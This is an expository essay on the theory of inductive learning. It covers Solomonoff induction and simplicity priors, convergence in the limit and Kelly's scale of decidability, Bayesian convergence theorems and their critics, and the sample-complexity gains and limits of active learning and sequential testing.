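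Nobody has found an agreed way to rule out bad machines. One proposal accepts only machines whose interpreters are short on some standard machine, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that someone then has to choose the standard machine.

No computer can carry out the method exactly, even with a good reference machine. The learner would need to know which programs will eventually print another bit, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can decide this in general. A practical version must stop each program after some time limit. Sterkenburg argues that any such version loses the guarantee that made the original attractive, because it never converges on some computable sources.

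### Does the theorem justify preferring short programs?

The theorem guarantees few errors if the source has a short program, but it gives no reason to expect that the source has one. Some theorists present Solomonoff induction as the mathematical foundation of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve preference.

Sterkenburg disagrees, arguing that the learner converges because it gives every computable source *some* weight, and that the preference for short programs plays no part. If the true source has weight w, the same proof shows that the total squared error is at most ln(1/w)/2. The learner would still converge if the user swapped the weights of a 10-bit program and a million-bit program, whichever of them was the true source. Sterkenburg adds that any prior counts as a preference for simplicity in some language, because one can always design a code that gives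 the shortest descriptions to the hypotheses the prior favours.

This seems right about whether the learner converges, but the speed depends entirely on the weights. After the swap, the upper bound on the total squared error for the 10-bit source would be about 347,000 instead of 3.5. Because the weights add up to at most 1, no more than 2ᵏ hypotheses can have a weight of 2⁻ᵏ or more. Any learner must therefore give most hypotheses very little weight, and the choice of which to favour is made before there is any data. Giving short programs the most weight is one such choice, and it leads to fast learning only if short programs in the chosen language can describe the world's regularities.

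The classical bounds on sample complexity do not justify the choice either, and here both sides agree. Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of a function that takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 and returns numbers in the same range. A learner has seen it return 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. Most people would guess that the function returns whatever number it receives, and so gives 0 for 0. But

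x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11),

with the result reduced to its remainder after division by 19, fits the three examples equally well and gives 9 for 0. The natural guess belongs to the class of rules ax + b, which has 361 members. The strange one belongs to the class x³ − 4x² + ax + b, which also has 361. The bounds depend on the size of the class, so they are the same for both.

In their August 2026 paper on neural networks that fit their training data perfectly, Sterkenburg and colleagues make the same point in general terms. A small class of only complicated rules has the same guarantees as a small class of simple ones, provided somebody chose it before seeing the data.

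Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that explanations of deep learning based on a preference for simple individual rules need a further premise, and they discuss possible sources for it. Some philosophers treat the simplicity of nature's laws as a basic principle that needs no justification, but Sterkenburg and colleagues think this explains little about why machine learning succeeds. Other possibilities are that the data are simple because of how people select, measure and organise them, or that simplicity is a good assumption only in particular fields. They cite Robert Batterman and James Woodward, who argue that deep networks succeed on photographs because real images share specific statistical patterns. They also cite Damien Teney and colleagues, who find that the usual preference for simplicity suits image classification but not data in tables.

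Sterkenburg and colleagues endorse none of these answers. The appeal to particular fields seems the easiest to test, since researchers can measure the patterns in a field and check whether a learner exploits them. But it does not show that a learner will work in a field nobody has studied yet, and a learner meant to settle all empirical questions would have to work there too.

A more specific version of the claim is that neural networks approximate Solomonoff induction. Chris Mingard and colleagues (2025) set a network's weights at random and recorded which yes-or-no function it computed. Functions with short descriptions under a standard compression algorithm appeared exponentially more often than functions with long ones. Sterkenburg finds this interesting but denies that it reveals a universal preference for simplicity. He argues that any practical learning method approximates Solomonoff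 induction for some choice of reference machine and time limit, so the label by itself explains nothing. In his view, researchers should ask which kinds of data suit the particular preference that Mingard and colleagues measured.

### Simplicity relative to what the learner already has

In their September 2026 paper, Ebtekar and colleagues reply to several of these objections. They accept that simplicity has no absolute meaning, and they accept Hume's point that past success cannot justify a bias. Evolution does not avoid this problem, because if the first creatures had carried out random functions like those in the example above, the ones that survived three days of tests would have done no better than chance on the fourth.

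They propose to measure simplicity from the learner's "information vantage point", meaning everything it can already access. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone with an internet connection can retrieve it with one short command. In their version of Solomonoff induction, every program can consult the learner's stored information, and only what the program adds counts toward its length. The learner's situation then largely determines which reference machine is appropriate. If the learner has access to a more suitable computer, its stored information can include an interpreter for that computer.

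The paper's main theorem compares this method with any rival predictor on any data. Up to a constant, the rival's advantage in log loss is at most the number of bits of information about the data that are in its code but not in the learner's store. If a rival finishes 1,000 bits ahead, its designer must have built in roughly 1,000 bits of information about the answers. Another theorem shows that no short procedure can be expected to create much of this information, even with random numbers. The paper concludes that the method may predict badly, but that no realistic alternative would do substantially better.

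This is a better defence than an appeal to the simplicity of nature, because it depends on what learners can do, not on what the world is like. It also answers part of Sterkenburg's complaint that the choice of machine is arbitrary. But no computer can run the method, so the guarantee does not apply to real systems. The theorem also applies only to log loss. The paper acknowledges that, when the score is the number of wrong predictions, the method is wrong every time on some sequences where either always predicting 0 or always predicting 1 would be right at least half the time. It describes such sequences as unnatural because no computable source would generate them.

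The paper's title also claims more than its argument establishes. The paper describes universal induction as the only *known* answer to where a bias could ultimately come from, but that does not make it necessary for successful prediction. The paper also describes the evidence that current AI systems resemble universal induction as preliminary. This evidence includes networks that learned to approximate Solomonoff induction from the output of random programs, but according to the paper, this training alone cannot explain the networks' success on new inputs.

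More important for the claim of rapid convergence, the paper's appendix concedes that Solomonoff's original kind of guarantee, which depends on the complexity of the source, is weak for general prediction. What a learner already knows limits which rivals it could build, but not how complicated the world is. The paper's preferred guarantee is therefore compatible with slow learning, as long as every realistic rival also learns slowly.

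Measuring complexity from a vantage point, however, shows how a knowledgeable learner could learn quickly. If its stored information already describes cameras, rooms and most of physics, a new phenomenon might add only a few hundred bits. Without noise, the learner would then make at most a few hundred wrong predictions plus a constant. Some of the stored information could come from thought alone. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that with unlimited computing power, perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. But they say that a learner in 1960 could not have been expected to work out the data from modern telescopes.

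## Reaching the truth eventually and knowing that one has

When the data contain no noise, Solomonoff's learner makes only finitely many wrong predictions, but it cannot determine when it has made the last one. E. Mark Gold developed a theory of this kind of success in 1967, in work on how people learn languages. His learner receives one example after another and names a hypothesis after each. It succeeds "in the limit" if, from some moment on, its hypothesis is correct and never changes, whether or not it can determine that this moment has come.

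Suppose a teacher picks a set of all the whole numbers from 1 up to some highest number. The teacher reads out members of the set in any order, with repeats, and eventually includes them all. The learner can always guess that the highest number in the set is the largest one read out so far. If the set is 1 to 7, this guess is right as soon as the teacher has read out the 7, and it stays right, but the learner can never rule out that an 8 will follow.

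If the set might also be all the whole numbers, no learner succeeds in every case. The teacher can repeat 1 until the learner guesses that the set is just 1, then repeat 2 until it guesses 1 and 2, and so on. A learner that succeeds on every finite set has to make each of these guesses eventually. The teacher therefore reads out every whole number, and the learner never stops changing its guess.

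This argument covers every possible learner, so more intelligence would not help, but better data would. If the teacher also names the numbers that are not in the set, the learner can guess "all the whole numbers" until the teacher names a missing one. From then on it can guess that the set stops just before the lowest missing number named so far.

### A scale of decidability

Empirical questions differ in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002, revised June 2026) uses the example of an ornithologist who examines ravens one after another without end. Suppose ravens can only be black or white. One white raven refutes "all ravens are black" and proves "some raven is white", but no number of black ravens can prove the first claim or refute the second.

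A claim is verifiable if, whenever it is true, the learner eventually has observations that rule out every alternative, and refutable if, whenever it is false, the learner eventually has observations that rule it out. The claim that the share of black ravens tends to exactly one half is neither verifiable nor refutable. A long-run share does not depend on any finite number of early observations, so whatever the ornithologist has seen, the share could still tend to one half or to something else.

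| Claim | If it is true | If it is false | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first raven is black | The learner knows after one bird | The learner knows after one bird | Decidable by a deadline |
| Some raven is white | The learner knows eventually | The learner never knows for certain | Verifiable |
| All ravens are black | The learner never knows for certain | The learner knows eventually | Refutable |
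| All but finitely many swans are white (the only alternative being that all but finitely many are black) | The learner reaches the right answer but never knows for certain | The same | Decidable only in the limit |
| The share of black ravens tends to exactly one half | No method is sure to reach the right answer, even in the limit | The same | Not decidable in the limit |

For the swans, the encyclopedia describes a learner that changes its answer only when more than 70% of the swans so far are the other colour. If the first 1,000 swans are white and all later ones are black, the learner starts by answering "white", switches to "black" after 2,334 black swans, and is right from then on. It still cannot rule out that the 2,334 black swans are the exceptions.

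If any sequence of ravens is possible, no method is guaranteed to settle on the right answer to whether the long-run share of black ravens is one half. An opponent could alternate black and white ravens until the learner answers "one half", then show three black ravens for every white one until it answers "not one half", then alternate again, and so on. The learner never settles on an answer, because if it stopped switching, the opponent would continue the current pattern forever and the learner would be wrong.

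The philosopher Kevin Kelly worked out this scale in *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* (1996) using topology, a branch of mathematics that studies sets without measuring distances. *The Topology of Statistical Inquiry* (Genin, 2018) uses Hume's example of bread to explain the connection. A learner can verify that bread will nourish people for any given number of days, but not that it will do so forever. Joining finitely many verifiable claims with "and" therefore gives a verifiable claim, but joining infinitely many may not. Joining any number with "or" always gives a verifiable claim, and the open sets of topology obey the same rules. By a theorem in Kelly's book, a learner can find the right hypothesis in the limit exactly when each hypothesis is equivalent to a finite or countable list of refutable claims joined by "or". For the swans, the list is "no swan is black, or at most one is, or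 at most two are", and so on.

Many scientific laws are general claims like the one about ravens. If such a law is true, no learner ever has data that rule out every exception, so no learner can be certain that it has found the right answer. The encyclopedia quotes William James's remark that "no bell tolls" when science has done so. This limit applies equally to a person and to a far more capable mind, but it is only a limit on certainty. If the ornithologist draws ravens at random from an unchanging population, a number of draws fixed in advance can be enough to establish a weaker claim with high confidence, such as that fewer than 1% of ravens are white.

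### Changing one's mind as seldom as possible

Critics have long complained that convergence in the limit is compatible with any behaviour in the short run. A learner that answers at random for the first billion ravens it observes and sensibly afterwards also converges. Kelly, Oliver Schulte and others reply by also requiring the learner to change its mind as seldom as possible.

Minimising changes of mind gives a reason to prefer "green" to "grue". Suppose that either all emeralds are green, or they are green up to some unknown date and blue afterwards. A learner that guesses "all green" until it sees a blue emerald changes its mind at most once. A learner that expects the switch after the third emerald has to change its mind if the emeralds stay green. If it then moves to "all green", a blue emerald may force it to change again. The argument is the same for someone who grew up with the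 words "grue" and "bleen". But it depends on which sequences are possible, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions versions of the problem in which it favours grue.

A method can have a limit on how many times it changes its answer but no limit on when the last change comes. The entry describes one such method, which finds conservation laws in particle physics (laws that exclude certain reactions between particles). It changes its answer at most once per known particle, or about 200 times in all.

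### The same scale for random samples

A random sample rarely rules anything out completely, since even a fair coin can land heads a million times in a row. Genin and Kelly (2017), in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability*, therefore relax the definition. A claim is statistically verifiable if, for any error rate chosen in advance, there is a method that affirms the claim with probability no higher than that rate at every sample size if the claim is false, and with probability approaching 1 as the sample grows if it is true. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) shows that no method can verify certain causal hypotheses even in this relaxed sense.

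"This coin is unfair" is verifiable in this sense, but a learner cannot know in advance how many flips it will need, because the number depends on the unknown size of the bias. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a learner needs about 32,000 flips for a 95% chance of detecting a bias of one percentage point, and a hundred times as many for a tenth of a point.

The claim "This coin is exactly fair" is refutable but not verifiable. As *Deduction, Induction, and Statistical Inference* explains for a similar case, a method that usually affirms such an exact claim when it is true will also usually affirm it when it is very slightly false. For example, a method that declares a fair coin fair 95% of the time after 10,000 flips also declares a coin with a 50.01% chance of heads fair at least 94% of the time.

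Assuming independent flips makes it possible to refute the claim that the long-run share is exactly one half. Without that assumption, no method could decide whether the claim is true, even in the limit. Allowing a tolerance as well lets the learner stop after a fixed number of flips, as a pollster does after a fixed number of respondents.

More data can make a method less likely to be right. Genin describes a hypothetical test with a better than 50% chance of recognising an effective migraine drug with 100 patients, but only a 40% chance with 150. He points out that many standard tests have such drops, and proves that for any statistically verifiable claim and any limit chosen in advance, some method keeps every drop below that limit.

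### Bayesian theorems about convergence

Bayesian learners seem to escape some of these limits, because several theorems guarantee that they reach the truth with probability one. For example, a learner might give "all ravens are black" a probability of one half and spread the other half over the possible positions of the first white raven (first bird, second bird and so on). Each black raven eliminates one position, so the probability that all ravens are black rises towards 1.

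How quickly it rises depends on how the learner spread the other half. If the probability initially given to positions after the nth raven is

½ × 1/(n + 1),

the learner is 99% sure after 98 black ravens. If it is

½ × 1/log₂(n + 2),

the learner needs about 6 × 10²⁹ ravens to become equally sure. Both learners converge to the truth.

The theorems generalise this example under different conditions. In 1949 Joseph Doob proved one for independent observations from a source with an unknown parameter, such as a coin's chance of heads. If the parameter is identifiable, meaning that unlimited observations would fix it uniquely, a Bayesian learner's probability concentrates on the true value, except for a set of values to which the prior gives a total probability of zero. A learner can fail if the true value is in that set. For example, if its prior is spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6 and the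 true chance of heads is 0.7, it becomes ever more certain of a value close to 0.6. This is consistent with Doob's theorem because the prior gave no probability to values above 0.6.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if two people see the same data and agree completely about which events have probability zero, each is certain that their forecasts of the entire future will become arbitrarily close. This theorem underlies Sterkenburg's point that a learner converges if it gives the true source any weight at all.

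The condition also covers events that depend on infinitely many observations, which makes it stronger than it looks. If Ann is certain that a coin's chance of heads is 50% and Ben is certain that it is 51%, both give every finite record of flips a positive probability. But they disagree about the long-run share of heads, so their forecasts never merge. If Ben instead spreads his prior smoothly over all chances from 0 to 1 and the coin is fair, his forecast for the next flip approaches 50%, but his probability that the chance is *exactly* 50% stays at zero.

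In 1982 Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir extended these results to every statement in a language that contains arithmetic and terms for the observations. They assume that the observations would eventually distinguish any two possible worlds. The learner's probability for each statement then tends to 1 if the statement is true and to 0 if it is false. The learner's own prior gives this convergence probability one. Two learners that give probability zero to the same statements also come to agree.

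None of these general theorems gives a rate, and the two priors about ravens show why they cannot. Statisticians have proved rates for many particular problems, but only by assuming more about the prior and the truth.

### Whose probability is it?

Gaifman and Snir's theorem applies even to the hypothesis "the share of black ravens tends to exactly one half", although an opponent who chooses the data can prevent any learner from settling that question. The two results are compatible because the learner's prior assigns a total probability of zero to the sequences on which it fails. The learner is certain to succeed only according to its own prior, and someone with a different prior might consider failure likely.

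Gordon Belot turned this into an objection to Bayesianism in *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013). He considers a learner that is open-minded about a hypothesis: whatever data it has seen, some further data would raise the hypothesis's probability above one half, and other data would lower it below one half. Such a learner must be certain that it will reach the truth. Yet Belot proves that the data sequences on which it never stops changing its mind are typical in a topological sense.

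"Typical" is defined here by a game in which two players take turns adding finite blocks of any length to a sequence. A set of sequences is typical if the second player can force the finished sequence into it, whatever the first player does. If the learner is open-minded, the second player can always add a block that pushes the learner's probability above one half, followed by one that pushes it below. The learner then never settles, even though its prior assigns this outcome probability zero.

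Simon Huttegger replied in 2015 that the problem mostly disappears if one considers a large but finite number of observations, because at any finite stage the learner can acknowledge some probability that it is still wrong. Adam Elga's *Bayesian Humility* (2016) identifies a different premise that a Bayesian could reject. The convergence theorems assume countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities is true equals the sum of their separate probabilities. Without this rule, a learner could give a probability of one half to some raven being white, but zero to the first white raven appearing at any particular position. Seeing black ravens would then never lower the probability that some raven is white. If all ravens were black, the learner would stay at even odds forever, and it could know this in advance.

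Jessi Cisewski and colleagues replied in 2018 that Belot's topological standard itself requires extreme opinions. In a topologically typical sequence of black and white ravens, the share of black ones so far swings forever between nearly 0 and nearly 1. Someone who gave typical sequences high probability would therefore have to be confident that observed frequencies never stabilise. This is a good reply to anyone who infers from Belot's theorem that Bayesian learners will probably fail, but it does not refute his narrower point that a learner's certainty of success is not evidence that it will succeed.

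David Freedman showed in the 1960s that the exceptions to Doob's theorem can be serious. If each observation has finitely many possible outcomes, a learner converges to the truth whenever its prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth. A learner that meets this condition can still become certain of something false when there are infinitely many possible outcomes.

In 1986 Persi Diaconis and Freedman gave an example from an ordinary problem, estimating a quantity from measurements whose errors are symmetric but otherwise have an unknown distribution. With a prior that looks reasonable and some error distributions, the Bayesian estimate swings forever between two wrong values, though the median of the measurements would converge to the right one. Careful statisticians can avoid such priors in problems they have studied, but a prior that seems to rule nothing out does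 not guarantee convergence in a new problem.

### A pattern that a given program misses

In 1963 Hilary Putnam found a limit that applies to every learner that is a computer program. He was criticising the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a formal method for all inductive reasoning. Putnam argued that such a method should be computable and should eventually detect every computable pattern, and he proved that no method can meet both requirements. Sterkenburg's short version of the proof constructs a sequence one bit at a time, always choosing a next bit to which the method gives a probability of at most 50%. Since the method is computable, so is the sequence, yet the method's predictions never converge to the correct bits.

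Take a learner that predicts a 1 with probability

(number of 1s so far + 1) / (number of bits so far + 2).

This is the rule that gives a bowl of oatmeal a 6/7 chance of being bland after five bland bowls. It starts by giving a 1 a probability of 1/2, so Putnam's procedure may choose a 0. The probability of a 1 then falls to 1/3, so the procedure chooses a 1, which returns the probability to 1/2. If the procedure chooses a 0 at every tie, it produces 0, 1, 0, 1 without end, and the rule never learns this simple pattern. A better program would learn it, but another computable sequence defeats that program.

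Putnam's proof shows that no program can learn every computable pattern, but it gives little reason to expect programs to fail on natural data. The sequence that defeats a sophisticated learner depends on that learner's predictions, and there is no obvious reason for it to occur in nature. An opponent with a copy of the learner and enough computing power could produce it.

### From eventually to quickly

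A limit theorem guarantees that, in every possible world, the learner is right, or very probably right, after some number of observations, but that number can depend on the world. A finite-sample bound gives one number that is enough for every world in a stated class. For example, enough flips will reveal the bias of any unfair coin, but no single number of flips is enough for all unfair coins. If the learner knows that any bias is at least one percentage point, about 32,000 flips are enough for every such coin.

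Genin argues that when no method can guarantee a bound on its errors, using a method that converges in the limit is justified because it is the best available. That seems a sound reason to adopt the method's current answer, but not to stop collecting data. It also does not support the claim of rapid convergence, because a method that converges in the limit would still do so if it ignored its first trillion observations.

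A finite-sample bound can support a claim of rapid convergence, as PAC bounds do for limited classes of rules. But Sterkenburg and Grünwald stress that such guarantees are relative to the class the user chose. Someone who claims that a learner would quickly settle every empirical question therefore needs a class broad enough to contain all the answers and narrow enough to have a bound. For exact claims about an endless series of observations, there is no such bound if the class allows the first exception to occur at any date.

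## Choosing the next experiment

Most of the guarantees so far concern passive learning, in which the learner does not choose its observations, such as the frames from a webcam pointed at an apple. In active learning, the learner chooses its observations and can sometimes learn from exponentially fewer of them. A very capable learner would presumably be good at choosing experiments, so active learning is the most favourable case for rapid convergence.

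### Halving the range

Suppose every fuse of a certain type blows above the same threshold current and survives below it, and the threshold lies between 0 and 1 on a suitable scale. An engineer tests a fuse at 0.5 to learn which half contains the threshold, then tests at the middle of that half, and so on. Ten tests leave an interval 1/1,024 wide, so any value in it is within 0.001 of the threshold.

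A passive learner instead gets records of fuses exposed to random currents. To be sure of the threshold to within 0.001, it needs one record from the thousandth of the scale just below the threshold and one from the thousandth just above. The probability that m records lack one or the other is at most 2 × 0.999ᵐ, which falls to 1% at about 5,300 records. For a tolerance of one millionth, the passive learner needs about 5.3 million records, while a learner that chooses its tests needs 20. If both learners name the midpoint of the interval they have left, a tolerance of 0.001 requires about 2,300 records or nine chosen tests.

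No learner could do much better than the engineer. Finding the right one of 1,000 equal parts of the scale takes 9.97 bits of information, and a yes-or-no test gives at most one. Halving the remaining range gives a full bit each time, because the fuse is as likely to blow as to survive. A random test late in the search has a nearly certain result, so it gives almost no information.

A learner cannot always create the case whose label it needs. Dasgupta (2005), in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, considers a learner that has a pool of unlabelled cases and pays for each label, as a hospital with many scans pays a specialist to read them. If the label changes at a threshold, the learner can sort a pool of 5,300 cases and find the change by binary search with 13 labels. It still needs all 5,300 cases, so the saving is large only if cases are cheap and labels are expensive.

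### When no question splits the possibilities

Suppose the fuses blow only in one narrow band of currents, a hundredth of the scale wide, which could be in any of 100 places. A test in which the fuse doesn't blow eliminates only one place, so the engineer may need 99 tests. No single test covers half the places, so the engineer can't find the band by repeated halving, which would take seven tests. About 459 random records would give a 99% chance of including the band. Choosing the tests avoids repeats and so reduces the number needed by a factor of about five, however narrow the band is. Dasgupta uses small intervals of this kind to show that active learning sometimes hardly helps.

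The laboratory found one infected blood sample among 1,024 in ten tests because it could mix samples. Testing each sample separately might have taken 1,023 tests. The saving is possible only if some experiment can cover half of the possibilities at once. A very capable learner might invent such an experiment where people have missed it, as the first person to think of mixing samples did, but one may not exist.

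Wide bands take far fewer tests to locate. If the band covers at least a tenth of the scale, at least one of nine evenly spaced tests is certain to hit it. Seven more tests at each end then locate its edges to within 0.001, for a total of 23. The number of tests needed therefore depends on the band's width, which the learner does not know beforehand.

Dasgupta uses a quantity ρ (rho) to measure how well questions split a hypothesis class. Of the pairs of rules still to be told apart, ρ is the share that a good question eliminates whatever the answer. For thresholds ρ is one half, and for narrow bands it is about ε. A learner needs at least about 1/ρ labels, and roughly d/ρ are enough, where d is the VC dimension. Good questions may also be rare. In one of Dasgupta's examples, a few unusual cases make halving possible, but the learner finds them only if its pool of unlabelled records is enormous.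 A learner that can search billions of records might therefore need fewer labels than one that can search thousands.

The freedom to construct cases can matter even more. Suppose a straight geological fault divides a square field into two kinds of rock, and a hole drilled at any point shows which kind lies there. A fault that crosses the field leaves at least one corner on each side, so holes at the four corners show which two edges it crosses. Ten more holes along each of those edges locate the crossings to within a thousandth of the edge's length. If the geologists may drill only along a circular road inside the field, the fault might cut off any short stretch of the road, so they must again search for a narrow band.

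Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, discuss this contrast for half-planes. For learners restricted to a pool, the star number, from Steve Hanneke and Liu Yang's *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014), determines exactly which infinite hypothesis classes allow exponential savings when the labels contain no errors. It is the size of the largest set of cases for which the class contains one rule and, for each case in the set, another rule that differs from the first on that case and no other in the set. If the star number is finite, the number of labels needed grows with log(1/ε). If it is infinite, as it is for narrow bands, the number grows at least as fast as 1/ε. For learners that may construct any case, Wang and Dughmi offer only a conjecture. They acknowledge that constructed cases can be unnatural or hard to interpret.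 For instance, nobody may be able to label an image halfway between a cat and a dog.

Exceptions to a rule often occupy narrow bands too. After ten tests by halving, the engineer knows the threshold, provided there is only one. If a manufacturing defect also makes the fuses blow in another band covering 0.2% of the scale, the ten tests will probably miss it. Without assuming a single threshold, the engineer needs about 4,600 random tests to establish with 99% confidence that the finished rule is wrong for at most 0.1% of currents. A learner can therefore rely on halving to save tests only if it already has good reason to trust its hypothesis class.

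Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman (2008) proved that active learning helps in the limit even in many cases where it seemed useless. Hanneke (2012), in *Activized Learning*, showed that when labels contain no errors, one can turn any passive method for a class of finite VC dimension into an active one that eventually needs fewer labels for every non-trivial rule. For a band of fixed width, for example, halving finds the edges quickly once a test hits the band. But the number of tests before the first hit depends on the unknown width, so the learner cannot predict when the fast phase will begin.

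### Smooth functions and sharp edges

For a smooth function of many inputs, a passive learner's error falls very slowly as data accumulate. Castro, Willett and Nowak (2005), in *Faster Rates in Regression via Active Learning*, proved that choosing where to measure does not improve this rate. For functions of k inputs with degree of smoothness α (alpha), even the best active method has an expected squared error of at least a constant times

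n^(−2α/(2α + k))

after n noisy measurements, and passive methods already achieve this rate.

A smooth function may have small bumps anywhere, and measuring it in one place doesn't help detect bumps elsewhere. The learner therefore has to spread its measurements over the whole range, as a passive design does. Choosing the measurement points better may still reduce the constant factor in the error.

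Choosing where to measure does help if the unknown detail lies along a boundary. Castro and colleagues consider functions that are constant except for jumps, such as a picture made of areas of uniform brightness. Their method takes half of its measurements evenly across the picture and the other half near the boundaries that this first scan reveals. Cutting the squared error tenfold takes about 100 times as many measurements with passive measurement and about 32 times as many with the two-step method. With further steps, the factor approaches ten, the lowest any active method can achieve. But if the first scan misses part of a boundary, the later measurements will not correct the mistake.

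In effect, active learning removes one dimension from the problem. The gain is large for a picture, which has two dimensions, but small when there are many variables. With ten inputs, a passive learner needs ten billion times as many measurements to reduce squared error tenfold, and the best active learner needs about one billion times as many.

### When answers can be wrong

Suppose the engineer's instrument gives the wrong result in 40% of tests, at random. Each result then provides at most 1 − H₂(0.4) = 0.029 bits, so finding the right thousandth of the scale takes at least 9.97/0.029 ≈ 340 tests. If 49% of the results are wrong, the minimum is about 35,000 tests.

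The simplest method is to repeat each of the ten tests until a majority vote is reliable, which takes about 230 repetitions each, or 2,300 tests in total. A better method is to keep a probability for every possible position of the threshold and always test at the point with half of the probability on either side. Even at 40% errors, choosing where to test is far better than taking random records, because the learner would need tens of thousands of them. Halving the tolerance still requires only one more bit of information, or about 34 more tests. All this assumes that the errors are independent.

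The exponential saving disappears when test results become less reliable near the value being sought. Real fuses of one type differ slightly, so the chance of blowing rises gradually with the current. Suppose it rises steadily from 0 to 100% over a tenth of the scale, and the engineer wants the current at which exactly half of the fuses blow. Near that current, each test is nearly a fair coin flip. Moving the current by 0.001 of the scale changes the chance of blowing by only one percentage point, so locating the halfway point to within 0.001 with 95% reliability takes about 9,600 tests close to it. Halving the tolerance quadruples that number. A passive learner would collect about nine-tenths of its records outside the range where the chance changes, so choosing the currents still reduces the number of tests, but only by a factor of roughly ten.

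Under Massart noise, every label is right with a probability clearly above one half. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*, consider this assumption too rigid for many real problems, because some cases, such as blurry images or ambiguous sentences, are much harder to label than others. Tsybakov noise allows such cases as long as they are rare. According to *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025), active learning typically brings exponential gains only for fairly simple hypothesis classes and under favourable noise such as Massart's.

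### When no rule in the class is perfect

The hardest case is agnostic learning, in which the learner makes no assumption about where the errors come from. For example, a fifth of all photographs might be so blurred that people label them almost at random, so that either 52.5% or 47.5% of them are labelled "cat". All the other photographs are labelled correctly. A learner that picks the less common label for the blurred photographs adds 0.2 × 0.05, or one percentage point, to its error.

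Finding out which answer is better for blurred photographs amounts to telling two coins apart. With a 5% chance of error either way, this takes about 1,080 labels of blurred photographs. An active learner can request only blurred photographs, but no choice of questions reduces the number of labels below that. A passive learner needs about 5,400 labels because only one in five of the photographs it receives is blurred. Halving the tolerance quadruples both numbers.

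In general, when the error rate L* of the best rule is much larger than ε, a passive learner needs a number of labels of order

L* × (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε².

For an active learner, the corresponding term is of order

(L*/ε)² × (d + ln(1/δ)),

which is L* times the passive number. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) notes that a number of labels proportional to L* times the passive sample is unavoidable in the worst case. For half-planes with L* at 10%, and both ε and δ at 1%, the two formulas give about 7,600 and 760, before constant factors. At a tolerance of 0.1% they give 760,000 and 76,000.

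For about two decades, nobody knew whether a learner could always achieve this saving. The usual algorithms requested a label only where the rules still under consideration disagreed. Analyses of these algorithms contained an extra factor, the disagreement coefficient, which measures how slowly the region of disagreement shrinks as the remaining rules get closer to the best one. For narrow bands, the region hardly shrinks, because bands that each cover 1% of the scale can together cover all of it. Price and Zhou (2023) therefore wrote in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* that active learning offers little or no improvement for some classes and sources.

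In *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, Hanneke (2025) removed the extra factor from the leading term. He proved that the leading term in the number of labels needed is always smaller for the best possible active learner than for a passive one, by a factor proportional to L*, and he gave an algorithm that achieves this. The result holds for every hypothesis class in which no rule is perfect. Hanneke and colleagues describe it as minimax, meaning it concerns the hardest problem each learner could face.

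The theorem is weaker than the title implies. It compares only leading terms, which dominate when ε is small relative to L*, and the other terms can be large. When L* is zero, for example, the leading term vanishes, but finding a narrow band still takes about 1/ε labels. The theorem also does not guarantee an exponential saving. If the best rule errs 40% of the time, the saving is a factor of about 2.5, ignoring constants, and the number of labels still grows with 1/ε². This agrees with the older view, summarised in *Active Learning via Regression Beyond Realizability* (2025), that fully agnostic active learning cannot in general greatly outperform passive learning.

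Accepting a less ambitious goal can bring back the larger gains. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) studies half-spaces when the inputs follow a bell-shaped distribution and the learner may construct its own cases. If an error a few times that of the best rule is acceptable, the main term in the number of questions grows only as a power of log(1/ε), and a second term covers finding the rarer label. A capable learner could then reach a fairly good rule quickly, even if finding the best one took very long.

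### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

Choosing when to stop also saves data. A learner that fixes the number of flips in advance needs about 27,000 to tell a coin with a 0.50 chance of heads from one with a 0.51 chance, with a 5% error rate either way. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that doesn't fix the number of flips. After each flip, the learner calculates how probable the whole record is under each hypothesis and takes the ratio. It stops when the ratio reaches 19 to 1 in favor of either hypothesis, because 19 is 95% divided by 5%.

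Each flip adds about 0.0002 to the logarithm of this ratio in favour of the true hypothesis, on average. The learner stops at +ln 19 in 95% of cases and at −ln 19 in the others, so the average at the end is 0.9 × ln 19, or 2.65. The expected number of flips is therefore

2.65 / 0.0002 ≈ 13,000,

about half the fixed number. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer flips on average under either hypothesis. For coins of 0.50 and 0.505, the average is about 53,000, compared with 108,000 for the fixed test. Halving the gap still multiplies the number by four.

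The test saves more flips when the true chance of heads is more extreme than either hypothesis. If that chance is 0.60, the test stops after fewer than 800 flips on average. Similarly, a new drug sometimes has a much larger effect than the researchers assumed, and a sequential trial can then end early.

The learner must fix its stopping rule before it starts. Someone who applies an ordinary 5% test after every flip of a fair coin, and stops at the first significant result, is certain to call the coin biased eventually. Checking the data as they arrive is harmless only if the standard of evidence accounts for the repeated checks.

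### The most informative experiment

Halving is a special case of a rule that the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956, now called Bayesian experimental design. Before each experiment, the learner calculates how much information about the unknown each available experiment should give on average (the mutual information) and chooses the one with the highest value.

Suppose a machine has one of four faults, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Test A is positive only for the most probable fault, so it gives one bit of information. Test B is positive for either of the two least probable faults and gives 0.81 bits, so the learner should start with A. If A gives a wrong reading 11% of the time, it gives only half a bit, and the learner should start with B.

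Looking only one experiment ahead can be a mistake. If the question is whether two hidden coins show the same face, looking at either coin alone gives no information, but looking at both answers it. A learner that ranks experiments one at a time would prefer almost any other experiment to looking at the first coin. Considering sequences of experiments solves this, but the number of possible sequences grows quickly with their length.

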